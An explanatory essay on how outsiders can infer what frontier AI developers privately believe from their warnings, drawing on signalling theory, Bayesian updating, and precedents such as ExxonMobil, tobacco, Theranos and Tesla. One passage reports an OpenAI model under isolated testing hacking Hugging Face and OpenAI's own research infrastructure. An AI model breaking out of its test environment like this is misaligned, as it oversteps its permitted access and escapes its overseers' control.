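# Inferring what frontier AI developers believe from their strategically timed disclosures

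## What is being inferred, and the basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and they choose what to release, to whom and when. A disclosure is any release of information by or from such a company, such as a blog post, regulatory filing, interview, leak or testimony. A company's internal assessment is what its staff and leaders conclude among themselves. Outsiders usually have to infer it from disclosures, and the people who make those disclosures care how outsiders will react.

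One example is OpenAI's warning on December 10, 2025 that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). "High" is the second-highest level on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scale for dangerous capabilities. As evidence, OpenAI cited its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking problems. The scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Readers have reasons to wonder whether OpenAI believed the warning. Calling a product dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and Fortune (2025) reported that some academics regard such warnings as a bid for attention. The doubt grew in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in frontier development, released new flagship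 models and filed to sell shares to the public within two weeks (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, 2026).

Any inference about motive should start from OpenAI's own wording, and "likely" is Axios's paraphrase. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that the company expects the upward trend to continue and is planning as though each new model could reach "high". A company can plan for an outcome it does not expect, so anyone testing whether OpenAI believed "our next model will be dangerous" may be testing a statement that OpenAI never wrote.

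### Three objects of belief

A belief about AI danger may concern what current models can do, what is coming, or how large the risks are. A developer may judge these differently even within a single system card, the report it publishes with a model on the model's tested capabilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* placed the model below the High threshold in cybersecurity and in the next sentence forecast that models would cross it "in the near future". Outsiders with access to a model can test a claim about what it can do now. They can check a forecast once its date arrives, but some forecasts, such as OpenAI's December warning, have no date. There may never be a decisive test of an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

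Two risk estimates involving Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values), show how easily a reader can confuse the three. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while rating the risk from existing models low, as reported by Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Eleven months earlier Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Hubinger was one of that report's two internal reviewers. The report concerned models in use in summer 2025, while the 10% concerned systems that nobody had yet built.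 A reader who missed this difference could think the public was being told one thing and the official record another. In a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger had already been positive about the alignment of current models and very worried about later ones.

### Whose belief

A company is made up of people whose beliefs and statements can differ. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and described its danger in two ways on the same day. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high'". Goldman (2026) quoted the post in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* and explained that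 this was the first model OpenAI believes could meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm. Altman's post had presented a precaution as a finding, and Goldman then presented it as the company's belief. Altman may simply have been keeping his post short, but anyone who took it for OpenAI's internal assessment would have credited the company with more confidence than its evaluators had expressed in writing.

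Staff and executives can also disagree on substance. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders expect a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees at several developers described their executives as out of touch with the severity of the risks. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills's reporting is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but the sources are unnamed and chose to talk, so it is a poor guide to how many employees hold each view.

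Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, described a different gap. In the posts that Maxwell reported, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose phrasing for the press that will "sound sensible" but express fear in private. Both accounts can be true, since an executive can fear the technology in general and still overrate the company's own safeguards. According to Coxon, Anthropic understands the stakes and races anyway, while many people at OpenAI have not grasped them. Hubinger backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". It is unclear how many colleagues "we" includes.

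At Google, the division is between the laboratory and its parent company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk. It also records that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, Meta's most prominent voices at the time, were consistent with each other in public; the institute credits them with the strongest counternarrative among the major companies.

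Lawyers also shape what a company discloses. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement, the S-1, with a section on risk factors that could harm the investment. A lawyer drafting that section considers what a court might later ask, and may include a danger that none of the company's engineers expect.

"Does OpenAI believe its warning?" is therefore too vague to answer. The question should specify the people, the claim and the date, as in "In December 2025, did the staff who ran OpenAI's cyber evaluations expect a model to reach High within months?" Which people matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Research staff are likely to know most about capability, but a forecast of whether the company will delay a launch depends on the views of whoever can delay it.

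### Sincere, mistaken, insincere or indifferent

Once we specify whose belief we are inferring and what it is about, four possibilities remain. The speakers may believe the warning and be right, believe it and be wrong, not believe it, or not care whether it is true.

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that coming models might raise the risk of bioweapons. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which, Axios noted, "did indeed rate" High. OpenAI assigned that rating itself, so it does not independently confirm the forecast or OpenAI's sincerity in making it.

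Arguments about honesty can easily overlook sincere error. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for it among midlevel managers whose business was turning mortgages into securities. Critics of the banks suspected that such people had seen the crash coming and kept selling the securities. The economists examined the managers' own home purchases and sales in 2004–2006. A manager who foresaw a crash could have sold a home or stayed out of the market. The average manager did neither, and certain groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. A shorter summary by the same economists puts the sample at 400 managers, many of whose jobs would have included understanding how the market priced these securities. The managers' personal housing decisions are strong evidence of what they believed, but they cover only midlevel staff and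 don't show what their chief executives thought.

A possible AI parallel is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models, under test in an isolated environment, had hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote on the company's behalf that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The AI agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which suggests the error was honest, since a company that knew what its models could do would have had every reason to guard that infrastructure better. But Brockman went on to recommend OpenAI's security tools, and admitting that the models are stronger than anyone thought could help promote those tools. If the error was honest, OpenAI underestimated its models, whereas critics of the warnings usually allege the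 opposite.

Insincere and indifferent speakers both say things they don't believe, but their internal records, if they ever come out, should differ. An insincere speaker holds a contrary view, which the records should contain. An indifferent speaker issues a warning because it suits the occasion and has never checked whether it is true, so the records would contain drafts and talking points but no assessment.

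Inferring what developers believe does not settle whether the danger is real, since a warning that nobody at the company believes can still be true. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that arguing over executives' schemes cannot show whether AI research is on course to kill everyone. What developers believe is evidence about the technology only to the extent that they are well placed to judge it and have judged it soundly.

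### Self-persuasion

Soundness is in doubt even for honest speakers, because people come to believe what they have an incentive to argue. This is usually hard to show because advocates choose their causes. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) avoided this problem in *Self-Persuasion* by studying four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, they asked the debaters how likely certain factual claims relevant to the motion were to be true, how often their side would win in the parallel debates, and how they would split money between charities. They collected 4,854 surveys from 473 debaters.

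Debaters judged a fact likelier to be true when it helped the side they had drawn, and they rated that side's case as stronger. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The charity choices showed only weak signs of an effect. Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the bias. When the economists raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros, they found no sign of an effect on factual beliefs and no statistically significant effect on confidence. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their case. The effect in the field was about a fifth of the laboratory average, but it appeared within a quarter of an hour, in people who knew their side had been assigned at random.

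Employees of a frontier developer have had years to be persuaded, and they were not assigned to their jobs at random. People who already think AI is momentous are more likely to apply, so both selection and persuasion shape what employees believe. Which beliefs are convenient depends on the job. Someone raising money gains from believing that the next model will be extraordinary, while someone about to launch a model gains from believing that it is safe enough. Coxon attributed to Anthropic the belief that other companies would build superintelligence less responsibly. That belief would be convenient for Anthropic's staff whether or not it is true. So someone with a motive to make a claim may still sincerely believe it, but their sincerity does not show that the belief came from evidence.

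### Signals, cheap and costly

The terms for weighing statements come from economics, and a used car sale illustrates all of them. A signal is anything a person says or does that lets others infer what that person knows. It can be unintentional, as when a seller immediately accepts the first low offer.

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker no effort or expense to make and brings no penalty if it proves false. "It has never given me any trouble" is an example. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticised economists for assuming either that such talk is never credible or that it generally works. A friend's text saying that she is waiting at the north exit is also cheap talk, but it is worth believing because she gains nothing by sending anyone to the wrong exit. Game theorists have formal models of the cases in between.

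A verifiable disclosure is one that a person can withhold but not fake. For example, someone selling a car can withhold its service records, but cannot invent them if the buyer can call the garage. A developer's score on a public test is verifiable only once outsiders can run the same model.

A costly signal is a statement or act that would cost the sender more if the sender did not hold the belief it conveys. For example, a car seller who promises to pay for a year's repairs risks much more money if the car is bad. A full-page advertisement is not a costly signal, even if it is expensive, because it costs the same whether the car is good or bad. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it delayed full API access, which developers use to automate a model at scale. This was closer to a costly signal than Altman's post. A company that feared misuse would get some protection in return for the lost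 sales, while one that thought the model harmless would get only publicity. However, OpenAI gave up only some sales, because paying ChatGPT users had the model from the first day.

### The updating rule

How far should a given warning move a reader? Probability theory supplies a rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before the warning, that the people in question hold the belief. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if they hold the belief, divided by its probability if they do not.

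Suppose a company would issue a certain warning with probability 0.6 if it believed the warning and 0.3 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. A reader who began at even odds (1 to 1) that the company believes the warning moves to 2 to 1, or about 67%. A more sceptical reader who began at 1 to 4, or 20%, moves to 2 to 4, or about 33%. The warning doubles the odds for both readers, but they still disagree because they started from different odds.

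The 0.3 is usually the harder number to estimate, because it averages over different kinds of companies that don't hold the belief. If half of them would find the warning useful and issue it with probability 0.5, and the other half have little use for it and issue it with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so it is sensible to try a range. If the true value is between 0.2 and 0.5, the reader who started at even odds should end between 75% (at 0.2) and 55% (at 0.5). That shift is modest, so one warning may not establish much.

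How far a statement should shift the odds that a company holds a belief depends only on the ratio between the probability that the company would make the statement if it held the belief and the probability that it would if it did not. If a company would issue a warning about human extinction with probability 0.9 whether or not it believed it, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Alarming content makes the answer more important, but it is evidence of belief only if companies that hold the belief are more likely to use it than companies that do not. A dull sentence in a technical appendix, which a company would write with probability 0.2 if it held the belief and 0.02 if it did not, has a ratio of 10 and would raise a reader's probability that the company holds the belief from 50% to 91%.

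## Starting from cases where the internal record came out

The updating rule requires prior odds, and one source is the history of companies whose private papers later became public. Outsiders can compare what these companies told the public with what their staff told each other. Two kinds of gap are relevant to AI. Oil and tobacco companies understated a danger in their products, while Theranos, a blood-testing company, and the carmaker Tesla overstated what their products could do.

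### Danger played down: ExxonMobil

In 1979 Exxon staff wrote in an internal study that, according to the most widely held theory, the trend in fossil fuel use would "cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In 1997 Mobil, which merged with Exxon two years later, told New York Times readers in an editorial-style advertisement that it was still unclear "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in any rise in temperature.

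This pairing is a little unfair because it compares two different companies 18 years apart, and the 1979 study also stressed the "great uncertainty" in climate models. A closer match for Mobil's advertisement is a 1995 primer on climate science that Mobil co-wrote as part of the Global Climate Coalition. The primer rejected the contrarian theories then in circulation because they "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of greenhouse warming.

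ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking quotations, which is easy to do in a large archive. It published some of the documents itself and invited people to read them all. In response, *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. Among those that took a position, 16 of 20 internal documents (80%) and 39 of 47 peer-reviewed papers (83%) acknowledged it. Only 3 of 26 advertorials (12%) did so, and 21 (81%) expressed doubt.

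The 80% depends on how one treats early doubts. Supran and Oreskes excused doubt that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. Without that allowance, 11 of 18 internal documents were mixed, 4 were doubtful and only 3 simply acknowledged the problem. The allowance seems reasonable, since many scientists outside the company had doubts then too. But the early doubts mean that Exxon's staff were privately closer to "probably, though we are unsure" than to certainty.

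All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the company's staff could have changed their minds. The peer-reviewed papers make that unlikely, because company scientists kept publishing work that assumed human-caused warming in the same years that the company paid for advertisements doubting it. ExxonMobil also objected that the study treated two separate companies as one. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes looked at advertorials from after the merger, and 12 of the 16 that took a position between 2000 and 2004 still expressed doubt.

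In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked 16 temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had built or run the models for 12 of them, often with academic collaborators. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with what later happened, depending on the measure. The projections implied average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models. Company scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had been detected. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

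The accuracy of the projections shows that the scientists knew their subject, but not what Raymond or Tillerson believed. An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee on warming in 1977, and a 1982 briefing containing one of the better projections circulated widely among managers, but a chief executive decades later may have read neither or may have trusted other advisers. A 1988 internal memo is better evidence of intent because it set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their classifications. They say ExxonMobil has not disputed those classifications.

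Journalists at InsideClimate News, and a separate team from Columbia University and the Los Angeles Times, revealed the internal papers in 2015. But much of the evidence had never been secret. Exxon's scientists published in ordinary journals, and one of them contributed to the 1995 IPCC chapter that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". Hardly anyone outside the field read this work. The median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations, while the advertorials could reach millions of readers. In the late 1990s, an outsider could have found the discrepancy between the company's science and its advertising without seeing the internal papers. The same comparison works on a smaller scale for an AI developer's system card and its chief executive's posts.

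### Danger played down: nicotine

In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive," and the others answered in almost the same words. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* sets those answers beside a memo of July 17, 1963 by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug," Yeaman wrote.

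The internal record contains much more than one lawyer's memo. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), a study in the medical journal JAMA, covers research and comment on nicotine by employees of Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco from 1962 to 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco’s Search for Stronger Nicotine* quotes British American Tobacco's scientists, who wrote in August 1979 that they were "searching explicitly for a socially acceptable addictive product".

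The papers came out because Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, copied them. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, two lawyers passed the copies to Congress, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent them to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-tobacco campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco. The box Glantz received held several thousand pages and arrived less than a month after the testimony, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back.

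It is hard to prove that the executives lied, because they testified 31 years after Yeaman wrote and spoke only about their own beliefs. They could also dispute what "addictive" means. At a later trial, summarised in FAMRI's *Brion Trial*, an industry witness argued that the company's documents used "addictive" to mean "habitual", as one might speak of caffeine. One of the executives had made a similar argument in 1994, insisting that cigarettes were no more addictive than coffee, tea or Twinkies. This argument is somewhat plausible when the evidence is a single word in a memo, but less so when the evidence is that scientists were looking for an addictive product to sell.

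Outsiders had good reasons to doubt the testimony at the time. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, and Time's *Scandal* recalls committee members ridiculing the testimony to the witnesses' faces. The seven competitors also gave nearly the same answer, which suggests that lawyers had prepared it, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thought. By 1998, four years later, the companies' interests had changed because the industry badly needed to repair its reputation, and several tobacco chief executives told Congress that nicotine was addictive or that smoking harmed health, according to Nautilus.

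### Capability played up: Theranos and Tesla

Theranos, which raised more than $700 million, told investors that its portable analyser could run comprehensive tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), which announced civil fraud charges, the analyser could complete only a small number of tests, and the company ran the vast majority of patient tests on other manufacturers' machines.

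The clearest contrast is in the revenue figures. According to the SEC's complaint, as reported by RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, founder and chief executive Elizabeth Holmes told a potential investor in 2015 that Theranos's net revenue for 2014 was $108 million. The company had recorded little more than $100,000. Optimism about a technology cannot explain overstating the previous year's revenue about a thousandfold, the way it can explain a bad forecast.

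Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. Juries later convicted Holmes and the company's former president, Sunny Balwani, of fraud. At Holmes's trial, a former laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use", Courthouse News reported. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million.

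The Wall Street Journal, not a regulator, first broke the Theranos story. KQED notes that Forbes had valued the company at $9 billion in 2014, before the Journal's investigation abruptly changed the coverage. Theranos was private, so outsiders had no public accounts in which to check its revenue, but they could test other claims. For example, an investor could have asked the Department of Defense whether the US military was using Theranos products on the battlefield in Afghanistan, as the company claimed. The SEC said this had never happened.

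Tesla's case is less clear-cut. In October 2016 it released a video of a Model X driving through Californian streets, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that the car drove itself with "no human input at all". Almost six years later, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a sworn deposition in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* carries the Reuters account of the testimony. Elluswamy said that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car trying to park itself had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. Asked whether the video showed the system then available in production cars, Elluswamy answered, "It does not", and testified that the aim was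 to show "what was possible to build into the system".

A second Tesla record concerns a forecast. On an earnings call in January 2021, Musk said he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human that year, according to The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved*. On March 9, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked CJ Moore, another director of Autopilot software, about Musk's messaging. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," one of them wrote in a memo. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes more of the memo. Tesla's cars were at Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise, while Musk was talking about Level 5, which needs no human. Tesla told the officials that Musk was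 "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and the company could not say whether the software would reach Level 5 by the end of the year.

The memo is an official's note of what Moore said, and Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* could not establish which tweet the memo refers to. Even taken at face value, the memo shows that Tesla's engineers disagreed with Musk, but not that he disbelieved the forecast, since people who extrapolate are often sincere. The video is stronger evidence of a misleading claim because viewers would take it to show what the car could do in 2016, and the team that made it knew about the interventions and the crash. But Elluswamy's testimony, as reported, does not establish how much of this Musk knew.

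PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained the memo through a public records request and published it in May 2021, two months after the meeting. The facts about the video emerged more slowly. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, and Elluswamy confirmed both under oath the following year.

Outsiders could have noticed that Tesla described its software more modestly where precision mattered. Its website said the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". California also publishes yearly figures on autonomous test driving, and Electrek pointed out that Tesla said it was testing on private roads and in states without the same disclosure rules.

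### How common are such gaps?

We know about these cases because something went wrong and a lawsuit, a leak or a records request made the internal files public. People have little reason to sue for the internal papers of a company whose claims turned out to be true, so these cases don't show that companies usually believe something different from what they say.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 companies make reassuring claims about their products, and staff at 100 of them privately disagree. If internal files come out at 20% of those 100 companies but at only 1% of the other 900, the public will see files from 20 companies where staff disagreed and 9 where they didn't. Someone who looked only at those files would estimate that staff disagree at 69% of companies, when the true rate is 10%.

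Famous cases are still useful for learning how gaps arise. In these four, scientists or engineers often had a more accurate picture than the public, and executives or advertisers chose what to emphasise. But such a pattern is evidence of a gap only if it is less common at honest companies. For example, Exxon's strategists planned to stress uncertainty, but an honest company would also do so if it were uncertain.

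Broader samples give a better idea of frequency. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales got around the selection problem by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed in 2002. These companies came under extra scrutiny whether or not anyone had suspected them. From the frauds this exposed, the economists estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in a given year and that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

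Fraud is an extreme kind of gap, and milder kinds are probably more common. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) studied dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. They reasoned that if managers release good news as it arrives but hold bad news until it builds up, bad announcements should contain more new information, so share prices should fall more on bad news than they rise on good news. They found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from prices rather than managers' files, and investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons. But it comes from ordinary companies rather than scandals, and it fits with studies of announcement timing.

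So the starting estimate should depend on the kind of gap. For a deliberate falsehood about a fact the company can look up, such as last year's revenue or a test score, about 10% is a reasonable start, though that figure comes from large public companies and most frontier developers have been private. The estimate should be much higher for slow or selective release of unwelcome findings, because even managers who wouldn't lie may put off an unpleasant announcement. For a chief executive who is more optimistic than the engineers, as at Tesla, there is no good estimate of frequency, but this gap requires no dishonesty and is probably not rare.

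### Can the wording give it away?

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) tested whether deception can be detected from the words US chief executives and finance chiefs use when discussing quarterly results on conference calls. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts for that period, then built statistical models to predict the label from the kinds of words the executives used. Deceptive executives referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and less often to shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used extreme positive words, such as "fantastic", more often and words expressing anxiety less often.

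When Larcker and Zakolyukina tested their models on calls they had not used to build them, the models beat a random guess by 6–16%. This was at least as good as models based on accounting figures, but it helps little in judging one speaker. If a model correctly classifies 60% of deceptive calls and 60% of truthful ones, the likelihood ratio when it flags a call as deceptive is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A reader who began with a 10% probability that the call was deceptive should then move only to about 14%.

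The labels have the selection problem too, since a lie that nobody caught counts as a truthful call. The method probably would not carry over to AI developers, because an executive answering analysts' questions has to improvise, while several people usually draft and edit a system card or a blog post. Sandefur's answer about nicotine was seven words long, and six other people gave much the same one. An impression that an AI executive "sounds evasive" probably deserves very little weight.

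### How AI developers differ

The oil and tobacco companies were responding to dangers that outside scientists had raised, but frontier AI developers often warn of dangers themselves, as OpenAI did about cybersecurity in December 2025. The concealment cases cannot be used to estimate how often such warnings are insincere, because those companies were not issuing warnings.

The precedents support opposite conclusions. If AI developers behave like Exxon or Brown & Williamson, their staff are privately at least as worried as the company admits. If they behave like Theranos, their technology is less capable than they claim, and any warning that depends on its capability is exaggerated too. A statement such as "our next model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks" is about both danger and capability, so a reader who picks one precedent has chosen an answer before looking at any evidence.

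ExxonMobil's later advertising is a partial precedent for a company talking about the risk of its own product. From 2005 the company mostly stopped disputing climate science in its advertorials. Supran and Oreskes found 15 advertorials from that period that acknowledged human-caused climate change, and 13 of them used the word "risk". But 14 of the 15 acknowledged it only by implication, mostly by discussing remedies such as energy efficiency, and none plainly stated that climate change is real and human-caused. Talking about risk let the company stop denying the problem without admitting anything in particular. OpenAI's warning was more specific because it named a type of harm and a level on a published scale, and gave test scores.

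A company can warn about future AI while reassuring customers about the model it sells today. The incentive to play down danger applies most directly to the product on sale, so the oil and tobacco cases are a better guide to claims that a current model is safe than to forecasts of catastrophe. Theranos and Tesla are a better guide to demonstrations and promises of capability. There is no close precedent with an open internal record for a company's warning about its own future products, although documents from the OpenAI litigation have begun to provide one. A reader should therefore start with a wide range of estimates for how likely such a warning is to be sincere, and give more weight to the speaker's incentives.

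## Working out what the speaker gains from each audience

A frontier developer speaks to several audiences at once and wants something different from each. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks how the same public signal might mean different things to AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. To judge a statement, it helps to list who will hear it and what the speaker wants each audience to believe. The table below does this for a warning that a company's next model may be dangerous.

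| Audience | What the company would like it to believe | How the warning could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Revenue will keep growing | Danger implies a powerful product | Governments may restrict sales |
| Customers | The product is useful and safe to adopt | They may buy protection against the danger | They may fear accidents |
| Recruits | The work matters and the company is responsible | The stakes sound high | Some won't want to build the thing |
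| Staff | Leaders share their concerns | Leaders seem candid | Staff may ask why work continues |
| Officials | The company deserves trust and a say in the rules | It looks responsible | They may regulate it or resent the alarm |
| Rivals | The company is hard to catch, or would keep an agreement to slow down | They may give up or cooperate | They may speed up |
| The public | The benefits justify the risks | The company seems honest | People may turn against AI |

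These entries are only a starting point, because an audience matters more when the company needs something from it soon. Investors, for example, matter most to a company about to sell shares. A row may also need splitting when members of an audience disagree. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, some of the company's investors held opposing views, as Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. The speaker's own interests may also differ from the company's, since a researcher who posts about extinction may care more about colleagues' respect than about the share price.

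### How much a biased speaker can convey

Suppose there is only one audience, and the speaker would like it to believe something slightly different from the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can convey by cheap talk. In their model, the speaker knows a number and sends a message about it, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the number. The more similar the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn.

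Suppose the number is a model's capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants an accurate estimate, while the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.05 too high. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the value that side wants.

The speaker can't credibly report exact figures here. If the listener took them at face value, a speaker whose model was at 0.60 would report 0.65. If the listener expected this and subtracted 0.05, the speaker would have a reason to add more.

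Rough categories can work, because a speaker who exaggerates has to jump to the next category and may overshoot. Suppose the speaker can say "low", "middle" or "high", and the listener's estimate is the midpoint of whichever range the message indicates. At the boundary between two ranges, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, or speakers just to one side of it would switch. So the estimate the speaker wants there, the boundary plus 0.05, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range runs from a to c and the upper one from c to d, then

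c + 0.05 = (a + 2c + d) / 4

which rearranges to d − c = (c − a) + 0.2. Each range must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the three widths have to fill the scale:

w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1

This gives w ≈ 0.13, so the cut-offs are near 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener's three estimates are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Four ranges would have a total width of 4w + 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so three is the maximum.

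When a model is at 0.40, the speaker would like the listener to estimate 0.45. Saying "middle" produces an estimate of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while saying "high" produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The speaker therefore stays honest and says "middle", because that estimate is closer to 0.45.

The speaker's messages are least precise at the end of the scale that the bias favours. "High" covers more than half the range, so a company that wants to look capable can credibly admit that a model is weak but cannot credibly distinguish a strong model from an extraordinary one. Conversely, if a company wants to play down danger, its reassurances are vaguer than its admissions. Even so, the three rough messages cut the listener's expected squared error by about 81% compared with hearing nothing. With a bias of 0.1, the speaker can credibly send only two distinct messages, and with a bias of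 0.25 or more, no message conveys anything.

Three is also only an upper limit, since there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything. A bigger difficulty in applying the model to AI developers is that the listener must know the direction and size of the speaker's bias. As the table shows, a company may want to sound more dangerous to one audience and less dangerous to another.

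### One statement, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, added a second listener. Their speaker knows which of two things is true, and each listener chooses between two responses. The speaker considers only one listener's response when talking privately, but adds up the gains and losses from both when talking publicly. This can either raise or lower a statement's credibility.

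One example is a firm that deals with bond-rating agencies and a union. Whatever its true condition, the firm wants a high rating and low wage demands, so it would tell the agencies that it is strong and the union that it is weak. Neither has any reason to believe what the firm says in private. But both hear a public claim, so claiming strength invites wage demands and claiming weakness hurts the rating.

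An example with invented numbers shows when this makes the firm honest. Suppose a strong firm gains 5 if the agencies think it strong and 3 if the union thinks it weak, perhaps because it is about to borrow to expand. A weak firm gains 3 if the agencies think it strong and 5 if the union thinks it weak, since a wage rise could bankrupt it. When speaking in public, either firm gains 5 by telling the truth and only 3 by lying. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

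A firm's claim to be strong or weak is informative only if strong and weak firms care more about different audiences. Opposing incentives from the two audiences aren't enough. If every firm gained 5 from the agencies by seeming strong and 3 from the union by seeming weak, strong and weak firms would both claim strength, and nobody would learn anything.

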